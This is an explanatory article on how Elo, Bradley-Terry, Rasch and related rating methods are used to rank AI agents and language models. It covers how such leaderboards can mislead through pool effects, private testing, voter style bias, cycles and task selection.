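# Skill ratings for AI agents: what they measure over time and how they mislead

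## Ratings, agents and benchmarks

A skill rating is a number estimated from many results, on a scale where the gap between two numbers predicts future results. Chess players have had ratings since the mid-twentieth century, and examiners have long used closely related mathematics to score tests. AI researchers now apply both methods to language models and to agents that run on them. Every rating depends on its pool, which is the set of agents, tasks and judges whose results went into the estimate. The number has no fixed meaning outside that pool, so a 1500 on one leaderboard may represent a different level of skill from a 1500 on another.

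### Agents and the tests they take

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software, tools and budget that let it act on a task over many steps. A language model alone takes in text and outputs text. To have it fix a bug in a program, an engineer connects it to software that provides the bug report and a list of commands it may use. The model outputs a command, such as one to open a file. The software runs the command and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the model signals that it is finished or the budget runs out. Engineers call this software the scaffold, and it supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions.

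A score therefore applies to the whole agent, including its scaffold and budget, and not to the model alone. The same model with a better scaffold, or with ten times the budget, is a different agent and may well score differently. Writers on evaluation do not always distinguish agents from models. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) refers to "agents (or models)" as a single set, and leaderboards often print only the model's name.

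They formally describe the testing problem as a set of tasks, a set of agents and a way to score any agent on any task. A benchmark fixes the tasks and the scoring rule. In the Arcade Learning Environment, a classic benchmark, the tasks are 57 old Atari games and the score is the agent's average in-game score over thousands of plays. Most benchmarks for today's agents use a cruder rule that only records whether the agent completes each task. The headline figure is the pass rate, which is the share of tasks the agent completes. An agent that completes 45 of 150 tasks has a pass rate of 30%.

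### Why people want one number

Pass rates are easy to understand and check, but they are poorly suited to charting progress over several years because benchmarks saturate. Once the best agents complete nearly all the tasks, even a better agent can't score much higher. Researchers then move to a harder benchmark, where scores start low again. The same agent can score 95% on the old benchmark and 30% on the new one.

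Not all models are evaluated on the same tests, partly because of cost. Lanctot and colleagues say a complete evaluation on HELM, a public collection of language-model tests, can cost thousands of dollars.

Suppose an agent from 2024 passed 90% of benchmark X, and an agent from 2026 passed 60% of benchmark Y. Nobody can tell from those two figures which agent is stronger. Now suppose a third agent took both benchmarks and passed 95% of X but only 20% of Y. Y looks much harder than X, and the 2026 agent did far better on it than an agent that scored slightly higher than the 2024 one on X. So the 2026 agent is probably the strongest of the three. A rating turns this reasoning into a calculation over hundreds of results, and it can track progress for longer than any single benchmark can, provided that enough agents took both the old tests and the new ones.

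In *AGI-Elo*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also object that averaging a score over a whole dataset hides how difficulty is spread across the cases, so the score gives little idea of how a model will do on any particular one. A pass rate of 60% could mean that an agent has a 60% chance on every task, or that it always passes the easiest 60% and always fails the rest. The difference matters when deciding whether to give the agent a hard task.

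### From paired comparisons to Elo

The statistics originally came from chess. In 1928 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a method for estimating players' strengths from tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952 while working on paired comparisons, in which a judge picks the better of two items, and the model is now named after them. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts this history.

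The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a positive number for its strength. The probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths, so a competitor of strength 3 has a three in four chance of beating one of strength 1. Nobody can observe the strengths directly, so a computer estimates them by finding the values that make the actual results most probable.

Under the rule, if A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at odds of 3 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1, even if A and C have never met. This lets a rating system compare competitors who have never played each other. The assumption may not hold in practice, since C might have a style that troubles A and nobody else.

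According to Hamilton and colleagues, the calculation requires that, however the competitors are split into two groups, someone in the second group has beaten someone in the first at least once. An undefeated competitor breaks this condition, and its estimated strength becomes infinite. The same problem occurs with saturated tests. If an agent has passed every task, the results show that it is stronger than the tasks but set no upper limit on how much stronger.

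In 1959, the United States Chess Federation made Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, chairman of a committee to review its ratings. Existing systems combined a player's percentage score with the strength of the opposition. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, Elo (1978) accepts that these systems produced sensible lists, but argues that a formula without a derivation probably hides assumptions, which may be false. He based his own system on probability theory. The American federation has used it since 1960, and the World Chess Federation, FIDE, adopted it in 1970.

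In the form that most people use today, the Elo formula reads:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Here A and B stand for the two players' ratings. If A is 100 points higher than B, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is 0.562. Dividing 1 by 1.562 gives 0.64, so the formula predicts that the higher-rated player will win about 64% of the games. With a lead of 400 points, the exponent is −1, 10 to that power is 0.1, and 1 divided by 1.1 gives about 91%, or odds of 10 to 1.

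Elo is the Bradley-Terry model in different units. An agent's Bradley-Terry strength is 10 raised to the power of its Elo rating divided by 400, so every extra 400 points multiplies the strength by ten, and about 120 points double it.

After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant, K, times the actual score minus the expected score. If K is 10, a player rated 100 points above their opponent gains 3.6 points for a win and loses 6.4 for a defeat. A large K lets the rating keep up with a fast-improving player, but it also makes the rating more sensitive to a few lucky games. A computer can instead fit all the ratings at once to the complete record of games. Lanctot and colleagues use both methods on AI agents.

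In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg checked the formula against about 2.1 million games between players rated 2000 or more. Chess scores a draw as half a point, so the "64%" above is a share of the points, which equals the share of wins only if no games are drawn. In Berg's data, equally rated players drew between 35% and 55% of their games.

The formula predicted players' shares of the points well. Its largest systematic error came from ignoring who moves first. White scored about 0.04 points a game more than predicted, an advantage equivalent to about 35 rating points. A smaller error was that weaker players did somewhat better in mismatches than the formula predicted.

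Berg then ran the same check on nearly 100,000 games between chess programs rated above 2900. In mismatched games, the stronger program did better than the formula predicted, the reverse of the earlier error. The errors are small compared with the formula's successes, but they suggest that a curve that fits human players may not fit machines in the same way.

The choice of curve is partly a convention. Elo's original version used the bell curve, under which a 100-point lead also gives 64% and a 400-point lead gives 92%. These predictions are so close to those of the formula above that hardly anyone could tell the two curves apart from results. At 800 points, however, the formula above gives the weaker player about one point in 100 games, while the bell curve gives about one in 430. Predictions for badly mismatched competitors therefore depend more on the assumed curve than on evidence.

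Two later systems extended Elo's. Mark Glickman's Glicko system, from the 1990s, adds a measure of uncertainty, which he calls the ratings deviation in *Glicko-Boost*, so that a rating changes faster when less is known about the player. *TrueSkill*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, added teams for Microsoft's online games. It treats a team's performance as the sum of its members' performances to estimate individual skill from team results.

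### The task as an opponent

At almost the same moment as Elo, the Danish statistician Georg Rasch was working on a problem from schools and the military. A test taker's mark depends on how hard the test was as well as on the test taker, and Rasch wanted to separate the two. The model that Rasch published in 1960 puts both on one scale. Each person has an ability, each test item has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

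chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Set this beside the Elo formula and the only differences are the units and the opponent. Hamilton and colleagues make the connection directly: meeting an opponent is like sitting a test whose difficulty equals that opponent's strength. So one can take the Elo formula, cross out player B and write in a task:

chance that the agent completes the task = 1 / (1 + 10^((task − agent)/400))

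One unit on Rasch's scale equals about 174 Elo points. On the Elo scale, a task's rating is the rating of an agent that has an even chance of completing it. An agent rated 1500 completes a task rated 1400 about 64% of the time and a task rated 1900 about 9% of the time.

Sun and colleagues built a rating system in which agents (models or humans) play "matches" against individual test cases, never against each other. A success raises the agent's rating and lowers the test case's. Failing an easy case lowers the agent's rating more than failing a hard one. They tried the system on six datasets covering vision, language and action, each with 7 to 20 models or humans.

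Much of the appeal of Rasch's version is that it can compare two agents on the same task in a way that doesn't depend on the task's difficulty. The comparison uses only the cases where exactly one agent succeeds. Suppose the agents are rated 1600 and 1500. On a task rated 1500, their chances of success are 64% and 50%, and when only one succeeds, it is the stronger one 64% of the time. On a task rated 1900, their chances fall to about 15% and 9%, but when only one succeeds, it is still the stronger one 64% of the time. Elo's formula gives the same 64% for a 100-point lead in a direct game.

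This is the mathematical basis for comparing agents that took different tests. It depends on the strong assumption that all tasks have the same discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Rasch's model is the simplest in a family called item response theory (IRT), and other IRT models let discrimination vary from task to task.

When every agent has attempted every task, Rasch's model ranks agents in the same order as their pass rates. An agent's rating then depends only on how many tasks it passed, so failing an easy task lowers the rating no more than failing a hard one. The model still adds a prediction for each task and a way to rate agents when some results are missing.

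### What the steps on a scale mean

Elo took his terms for types of scale from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, and temperature illustrates them. Someone who steps outdoors in several cities can rank them from coldest to warmest. This gives an ordinal scale, which shows the order but not the size of the gaps, so the fourth city may be slightly warmer than the third or twenty degrees warmer. A Celsius thermometer gives an interval scale, on which equal differences mean equal amounts, so the rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same as the rise from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because ratios require a true zero. The Kelvin scale has one, and on it the rise from 10°C to 20°C is only 3.5%.

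It is safest to treat a pass rate as an ordinal measure of ability, because going from 40% to 50% may take a much smaller or larger improvement than going from 85% to 95%, depending on the tasks in the set. Elo claimed that chess ratings form an interval scale, and in one sense they do, since a 100-point gap means the same expected score between beginners as between grandmasters. The zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so a player rated 2800 is not twice as good as one rated 1400. Equal rating gaps correspond to equal winning odds, and treating them as equal differences in chess skill requires a further argument.

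That argument is reasonable for chess, because being good at chess is more or less the same as winning at it. The argument is harder to make for a "software engineering" rating based on bug fixes checked by automatic tests, because engineers also decide what is worth building and maintain their code for years. A scale could have perfectly equal intervals for passing such tests and still be a poor guide to engineering. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a score measures what people say it measures. Construct validity depends on which tasks are in the pool, so refining the formula can't provide it.

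### Kinds of score in use in late 2026

- Pass rates give the share of one benchmark's tasks that an agent completes.
- Composite indices take a weighted average of several benchmark scores.
- Elo-type leaderboards, such as those of Arena, rate models from head-to-head contests, often with people voting for the better of two answers.
- Scores against human competitors place an agent among the people who entered the same contest.
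- Capability indices put models on a single scale; the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, does so by fitting an IRT-type curve to many benchmarks, and Anthropic reports an index of its own, the AECI.
- Time horizons, from the evaluation group METR, give the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

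## Ratings from contests between agents

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the results at once can give quite different ratings from applying Elo's update after each match, even though the two methods share a formula.

### Turning results into numbers

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, each play 100 matches against each of the others. A beats B 75 times, B beats C 75 times and A beats C 90 times. To fit ratings to all the results at once, a computer can start by giving every agent the same rating, say 1500. At equal ratings, each agent should win half of its 200 matches. A won 165, so the computer raises A's rating. C won only 35, so the computer lowers C's rating. B won exactly 100, so its rating stays the same. The computer then recalculates the expected wins from the new ratings and adjusts them again, repeating this until every agent's expected total matches its actual total.

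That happens with A at 1691, B at 1500 and C at 1309. Winning 75 games in 100 means odds of 3 to 1, which corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log10(3), or about 191 points. A leads C by twice that gap, which means odds of 9 to 1, or 90 wins in 100.

Real results rarely fit a set of ratings exactly. If A had beaten C only 80 times, no ratings would reproduce all three results. The best fit would put 149 points between A and B, and between B and C, instead of 191. It would predict that A beats B 70 times and C 85 times. A's lead over B would shrink by 42 points, even though A still beat B 75 times in 100. An agent's rating depends on its results against all its opponents, so doing unusually badly against one of them can change its position relative to all the others. If C usually beat A, the results would form a cycle that no ranking could fit.

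Elo calculates each update from only the current ratings and the latest result, so the order of the results matters. Suppose A and B play only each other, both starting at 1500, with a K of 32. If A wins 75 matches and then loses 25, it finishes roughly 270 points below B, but if the 25 losses come first, it finishes about 545 points above. Fitting all the results at once puts A 191 points ahead in either case. Results seldom come in such streaks, and a smaller K reduces the effect.

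A language model usually stays the same between matches, so there is less reason than in chess to favour the latest results. Arena, the best-known leaderboard of this kind, began with Elo updates and later switched to a Bradley-Terry fit (Singh, Nan and colleagues, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025). The choice of method may matter less than theory suggests. Lanctot and colleagues found that Elo was consistently reliable at ranking agents from limited data, despite its known theoretical flaws, though a newer method, Soft Condorcet Optimization, did clearly better on real Atari results.

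### Only the gaps mean anything

Both methods estimate only the gaps between agents, so whoever runs the ratings has to choose a zero point. They can set the pool's average to a round number or hold one agent at a chosen value. At one time, the code for Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) held Mixtral-8x7B, an old open model, at 1,114. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* describes multiplying ratings by 400 and adding 1,000 as "purely cosmetic". The sample output in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's guide to its leaderboard code, puts the top models of 2025 near 1,080, while the public text leaderboard uses a different zero point and puts leading models near 1,500.

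The choice matters only when comparing scores over time. Suppose a stronger agent, D, joins the original three and beats A 75 times in 100. A, B and C haven't changed, and neither have the gaps between them. But if the system keeps the pool's average at 1500, A drops from 1691 to 1595, B from 1500 to 1405 and C from 1309 to 1214. If the system holds B at 1500 instead, all three keep their ratings and D comes in at 1882.

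Agent Arena, which Arena opened in June 2026, rates models on users' working sessions rather than asking people to choose between two answers. Arena explains that it assigns models to sessions at random, records signs of success such as the user's approval, and measures how much better each model does than a baseline mix of models. Scores of this kind fall when the field improves. On 18 November 2026 Arena anchored the scores to a set of established models so that, as quoted in Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, "a model's score doesn't drop just because the field average changes".

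Even with an anchor, ratings can shift because the prompts or the judges change. Suppose users start asking for more code, and B is relatively good at code. A now beats B only 64 times in 100. With B held at 1500, A falls from 1691 to 1600, although A hasn't changed.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several changes that could have such effects. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into contests. These chats added longer, harder prompts and more coding, and Arena warned that some scores might shift slightly. It has also started to discard votes from people with anomalous voting patterns, thin out prompts that recur too often (about 10% of all votes), and give less weight to match-ups that occur unusually often.

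A falling Arena score can't confirm that a company has quietly made its model worse, perhaps to save on computing, though people read it as proof. *Arena AI Model ELO History*, a tracking site that appeared in 2026, promises to expose "hidden nerfing" and treats a downward trend between releases as degradation. The suspicion is reasonable because companies do alter models after release, but in the example above, three unchanged agents each lost 95 points overnight. If other old models fell by the same amount at the same time, the scale's zero point probably moved. If only one fell, a change in its prompts or opponents could still be the reason.

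With Elo updates, the winner gains the points the loser gives up, so strong newcomers take points away from older models. This is a common reply to the accusation, but it doesn't apply to ratings fitted to all the results together.

The chart could also miss a decline in the model. Suppose a model has 45,000 old votes and gets 5,000 more after its developer makes it 50 points worse. If old and new votes count equally, its score falls by only about 5 points, which is easy to mistake for noise. A better test would compare the model's results before and after the suspected change, against the same frozen opponents and on the same kinds of prompts. Running a fixed set of tasks every month with the same scaffold would be better still.

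### What counts as a win

The rating formula is the same whether a "win" is a stranger's vote or a checkmate, but the rating means something different in each case. The main contests differ a good deal in what they reward.

On Arena's text leaderboard, a visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy in force since April 2026, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard. In September 2026 Arena published a selection of the best models at each price. Claude Fable 5 scored 1506, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1505 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored 1500. (Arena has since added newer models, among them GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.)

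The same list includes IBM's small Granite 4.1 8B at 1306. Granite costs $0.09 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) and Fable 5 costs $40, yet the 200-point gap between them implies that Granite would still win about 24% of their votes. Presumably many prompts are easy enough for either model, so voters choose between the answers by taste. A difference that matters a lot on hard tasks may therefore look small on Arena.

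The person who asks a question votes for the answer that looks better to them, but they may be unable to check it. Developers can tune a model to win these votes. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had customised for human preference. Arena later said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025), and it tightened its rules.

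GDPval-AA compares finished work instead of chat answers. It builds on GDPval, a task set that OpenAI published in 2025. The tasks come from 44 occupations and call for deliverables such as spreadsheets, slides and reports. OpenAI had experts from each occupation compare the AI's work with a human professional's. For GDPval-AA, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gives agents the 220 public tasks and a common scaffold for running commands and browsing the web. An AI grader compares two agents' deliverables with the agents' names hidden, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns its choices into ratings. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 led OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by about 144 points, which means the grader should pick Opus 4.6's work about 70% of the time.

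These tasks are much closer to paid work than most Arena prompts are. But a win means that an AI grader preferred one file to another, and its preferences may differ from an employer's. The grader also has to pick a winner when no client would accept either report, so a 70% win rate is possible whether both agents do excellent work or neither does usable work.

Contests between agents need no judge of quality, because the rules decide who wins. In *CodeClash* (2025), John Yang and colleagues had agents write programs that compete in games. In each round, the agents edit their code, then the programs play each other for points, resources or survival. Eight models played 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds across six games, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first overall. Untidy code can still win, and the agents' files became messier and more repetitive as the rounds went on.

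Yang and colleagues also found that the best models lost every round against a program written by a human expert. Those models are now more than a year old, so the result is weak evidence about current agents, but it illustrates a limit of any closed pool. The ratings showed which of the eight models was strongest, but not how far all eight were from a competitor outside the pool.

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a competition platform, opened Kaggle Game Arena in August 2025 with a chess knockout for eight general-purpose models. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. A model that failed four times to name a legal move lost the game, so some early wins depended more on keeping track of the board than on playing good chess. A knockout also gives each model few games, so Kaggle bases its ratings on many games between every pair of models. Kaggle added poker and the bluffing game Werewolf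 in February 2026, when Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess ratings.

### Private testing and the luckiest of ten

A developer can raise a contest rating without improving its model by entering many versions and publishing only the best score. The gain depends on how noisy the scores are. Against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a rating (the typical size of its random error) is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or about 11 points with 1,000 votes.

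Suppose a company enters ten identical copies of a model whose true score is 1200 and publishes only the highest score. Each copy scores somewhat above or below 1200 by luck. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true score, or about 1217. With 27 copies, the average excess is about 2 standard errors, giving 1222.

In practice the versions would differ, so part of the gain would be real. If the true scores of ten versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, the version with the highest measured score will on average score 35 points above the mean of the ten. About 27 of those points are due to voters actually preferring that version, and about 8 are due to luck.

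Singh and colleagues brought this practice to wide attention. They examined data on 2 million Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and identified 27 private versions that Meta was testing before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. In a small experiment, they entered two identical copies of one model on Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they disclosed this.

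The paper's estimate of the total effect is less reliable. Its summary of a simulation reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while its main text reports about 50 points from testing twenty. These figures can't both be right for the same simulation, because choosing from more versions should never produce a smaller gain.

Arena replied that the researchers had picked the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. It estimated the boost at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The rough formula above gives 14 for identical copies, so Arena's figure is plausible. Arena also pointed out, correctly, that the uncertainty ranges of the two identical copies overlap. A gap of 17 points is unremarkable at that level of noise, but a company can still exploit the noise by testing several copies and publishing only the highest score.

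Arena's main defence is that new votes reduce the effect of luck. If a score combines 1,000 votes from the private test with 3,000 fresh ones, an excess of 17 points shrinks to about 4, and it disappears if only fresh votes count. Since September 2025 Arena has marked the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until enough fresh votes have come in. Its policy still lets developers test several versions in private, and it doesn't publish the scores of versions they withdraw. Willison objected to Arena's first replies on this point, arguing that companies have an incentive to game the system and that the public loses useful information about how well those companies are doing.

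So luck alone probably adds 10 or 20 points at first, and less later. That is small compared with the gap between a leading model and a cheap one, but more than the 6 points that separated the top three models on Arena's September list.

Access to data may matter more in the long run. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, and a developer can study the prompts its model receives. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the result doesn't carry over to live human votes. That is a fair objection about the size of the effect, but a developer might still learn what Arena's voters like without making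 its model better at much else.

### Near ties and answer style

Ranks are much more fragile than ratings when the leaders are close together. A one-point lead, such as Claude Fable 5's over Claude Opus 4.6, means winning 50.14% of the contests between them. In 10,000 contests, that is 5,014 wins to 4,986, so removing 29 of the leader's wins would reverse the order.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched real data for the votes with the most influence on the rankings. In one Chatbot Arena dataset, dropping 0.003% of the votes, chosen this way, was enough to change the top-ranked model. Dropping the same number at random would hardly ever do so. The finding is a good reason to ignore a lead of a point or two, but it casts little doubt on a lead of 100 points. LMArena now reports a rank spread beside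 each model's rank, which shows the positions compatible with the uncertainty in its score.

More votes would settle near ties, but they wouldn't remove a bias that most voters share. Voters may favour long answers with headings, bold type and lists, whatever the content. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started Chatbot Arena, introduced a correction known as style control. It adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

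log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + effect of style × (difference in style)

A single fit estimates both the models' strengths and the effect of style from the votes. If longer answers tend to win even after accounting for which models wrote them, the fit assigns that advantage to length and removes it from the models' ratings. With this correction, GPT-4o mini fell in the rankings and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

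Arena now handles other biases in the same way. In the converted chats it began counting in May 2026, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. The Arena changelog describes an extra term for each bias.

Such corrections work only for features someone has thought to measure, and they can go too far. A longer answer sometimes wins because it includes something useful that the shorter one left out, but a correction based on word count treats that content the same as padding. The right correction also varies with the task. In August 2025 Arena found that style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat, and it returned to the plain Bradley-Terry model for its search leaderboard while it studied them.

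## Cycles, duplicates and the choice of tasks

A contest rating, even one corrected for style, places agents on a line from weakest to strongest. That makes sense only if their results are transitive, meaning that when A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A also usually beats C. The Bradley-Terry model also requires A to beat C at a specific rate, determined by how often A beats B and B beats C. Rock, paper and scissors violate both conditions, and agents with different styles of play might too.

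### A cycle of three

Suppose A beats B in 90 of 100 games, B beats C in 90 of 100, and C beats A in 90 of 100. Each agent wins 90 games against one opponent and 10 against the other, which is half of its 200 games. The fit therefore rates all three at 1500 and forecasts 50% for every match, although the true win probability is 90% or 10%. More games would narrow the error bars around 1500, making the ratings look more certain, but wouldn't improve the forecasts.

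Adding an exact copy of C to the pool changes the ratings, even though A, B and C play as before. The copy splits its games with the original evenly. B now has two opponents that it usually beats and wins 190 of its 300 games, while A has two that it usually loses to and wins only 110. The fit puts B at 1572, C and its copy at 1500 and A at 1428. These ratings give A about a 30% chance against B, although A beats B nine times in ten. With ten copies of C in the pool, B leads A by about 515 points and the forecast for A falls to 5%. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives a version of this example with win rates of about 99% and 1% instead of 90% and 10%.

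Duplicates can distort ratings even without a cycle. In an earlier example, A beat B 75 times in 100, B beat C 75 times and A beat C only 80 times, which put A 149 points ahead of B. As copies of C join that pool, the games against C dominate the fit and A's lead over B shrinks towards 50 points. Copies would not change the ratings if the results matched the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but the ratings depend more on who else is in the pool as the fit gets worse.

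Near-copies are common in AI. Companies release one model in several sizes and settings, and some also enter many private versions on Arena.

### Separating the order from the cycle

Balduzzi and colleagues show how to measure the misfit. They convert each win rate into log-odds, which can be expressed in Elo points. A 75% win rate is a lead of 191 points, and an 80% win rate is a lead of 241. An agent's average lead over the whole pool, counting its lead over itself as zero, determines its rank. The part of the lead between two agents that the difference between their averages doesn't explain is cyclic.

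In the example with 75, 75 and 80 wins, A's average is 144, B's is 0 and C's is −144. Based on these averages, A should lead B by 144 points, B should lead C by 144 and A should lead C by 288. The actual leads are 191, 191 and 241. Subtracting the expected leads from the actual ones leaves 47 points for A over B, 47 for B over C and 47 for C over A, which is a small rock-paper-scissors cycle on top of an ordinary ranking. In the 90% cycle, all the averages are zero, so the cycle accounts for the full lead in each pairing.

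In a test on eight Go programs, seven versions of AlphaGo and a rival called Zen, three of the programs formed a cycle: Zen, an AlphaGo version that relied on a "value" network, which judges positions, and another that relied on a "policy" network, which suggests moves. An extended Elo rating, which gives each program two extra numbers to describe its cyclic results, did much better than ordinary Elo.

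| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo forecast | Extended Elo forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Some improvement over Elo was inevitable, since the extended rating uses 16 extra numbers to describe 28 pairings. But the cycle was large, and no rating with a single number per program could have reproduced it.

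The same paper proposes Nash averaging, a rating that ignores duplicates. It is based on a game in which two people each choose an agent, or a mix of agents in some proportion, to play against the other's choice. At least one mix does not lose on average, whatever the other person chooses. Game theorists call such a mix a Nash equilibrium. If there are several, the method uses the most even one, and an agent's rating is its average log-odds of winning against that mix. In the 90% cycle, the mix is a third of each agent, and all three score zero. If a copy of C is added, each of the two copies makes up a sixth of the mix, and every score stays at zero.

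If one agent beats all the others, however, the mix is that agent alone, and only results against it count. This can make the ratings jump. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C equally often, and A and C are almost even. If A wins slightly under half its games against C, the three form a cycle and all score zero. If a few more wins against C bring A slightly over half, B's rating drops by about 260 Elo points, even though B played in none of those games.

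Nash averaging can also rate agents on tasks, by treating the evaluation as a game in which one side chooses agents and the other chooses the tasks on which those agents do worst. Balduzzi and colleagues re-rated 20 Atari agents on 54 games this way, and human players tied for first place with the best programs. They concluded that the reported better-than-human results came from a set of games that suited the programs. They may be right, but choosing the tasks that are hardest for the leading agents is always likely to narrow their lead. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that the result may depend on only a few tasks even when data is plentiful, and that users cannot give an important task more weight.

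### Tasks as voters

Agents on a benchmark don't play each other, but each task ranks them by score, much as a voter ranks candidates. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, proposed using election rules on these rankings instead of averaging the scores. Elections can produce cycles of their own. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example with three agents, here called P, Q and R, and nine tasks:

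- Four tasks rank them P, Q, R.
- Three tasks rank them Q, R, P.
- Two tasks rank them R, P, Q.

P outranks Q on six tasks, Q outranks R on seven and R outranks P on five, so majority voting produces a cycle.

HELM, the collection of language-model tests, avoids this by using the mean win rate, which is the share of comparisons an agent wins across all tasks and opponents. P and Q tie with 10 wins each out of 18, and R has 7. If a fourth agent joins that is worse than Q on all nine tasks but worse than P on only six, Q moves ahead of P by 19 wins to 16, even though the order of P and Q on each task is unchanged.

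The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule can avoid every problem of this kind. If there are at least three agents and two tasks, and the tasks may rank the agents in any way at all, no rule for combining the rankings can do all of the following:

- always produce a consistent order, with no cycles
- put A above B whenever every task does
- prevent any single task from deciding every comparison
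- order A and B using only the way the tasks order those two.

Majority voting can produce an inconsistent order, and the mean win rate violates the last condition. The theorem doesn't apply to averaging the scores, because averaging uses the size of the gaps as well as the order. But averaging counts a point on every task equally, so a task with widely spread scores can dominate the result.

Zhang and Hardt then measured how much such problems affect existing benchmarks. They defined a benchmark's diversity as how much the rankings from its tasks differ, and its sensitivity as how far an irrelevant change can move the final ranking. For seven benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which pulls all scores on that task towards chance without altering their expected order. For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, they added weaker models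 and checked whether the order of the top fifth changed.

More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for the others. The Open LLM Leaderboard, whose tasks disagreed strongly, had a diversity of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the worst change reversed the order of 54% of model pairs. SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and the worst change reversed 12% of pairs.

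These are worst cases, since the researchers searched for the most damaging change and allowed it to randomise 99% or more of a task's answers, which almost deletes the task. When they kept at least half the answers intact, the figure for the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 13%. The trade-off is still hard to avoid, because task weights determine the overall ranking unless all the tasks produce the same one.

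Even on SuperGLUE, which model comes first depends on the choice of tasks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) re-ranked 55 models using different selections of the benchmark's eight tasks, and six different models each came first in at least one selection.

The choice of rule also affects how easily a developer can cheat by training a model on the test tasks. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, assumed that such training puts a model first on the chosen tasks and changes nothing else. On BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 tasks and results for 4,507 models, the median model would need to train on 13 tasks to top the leaderboard under plain averaging, 12 under majority voting and 22 under the mean win rate. The mean win rate is presumably harder to rig because the leader already beats most of the other models on most tasks, so coming first on one more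 task does little to close the gap. However, the mean win rate also lets the addition of irrelevant models change the order of the leaders.

### Elo in a test against its rivals

These flaws show that Elo can fail, but not how often. Lanctot and colleagues compared 17 methods on ranking agents with as little data as possible. In each round, a method selects a task and two agents, receives a noisy score for each agent and outputs a new ranking. Most methods select at random and differ only in how they combine the scores. The researchers averaged each method's error over 10,000 rounds, so a method does well by getting close to the true ranking early.

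The synthetic data had eight agents and 50 tasks. The researchers chose a true order of the agents at random and then gave each task its own ranking, which could differ from the true order a little or a lot. For the Atari test, they simulated scores from the published results of eight agents on 57 games. The table gives the average error in identifying and ordering the top three agents, where 0 is perfect.

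| Method | Synthetic, tasks mostly agree | Synthetic, tasks vary more | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging of scores | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |
| Elo, fitted to all results | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Proportional representation | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.045 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 |
| Ranked Pairs | 0.020 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.285 | 0.241 (online version) |

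Ranked Pairs is an election rule that accepts the most lopsided majorities first and skips any that would complete a cycle. Proportional representation selects a smaller set of tasks that represents the full range of rankings. It performed best when it kept all the tasks, so its advantage probably came from how it combines the results.

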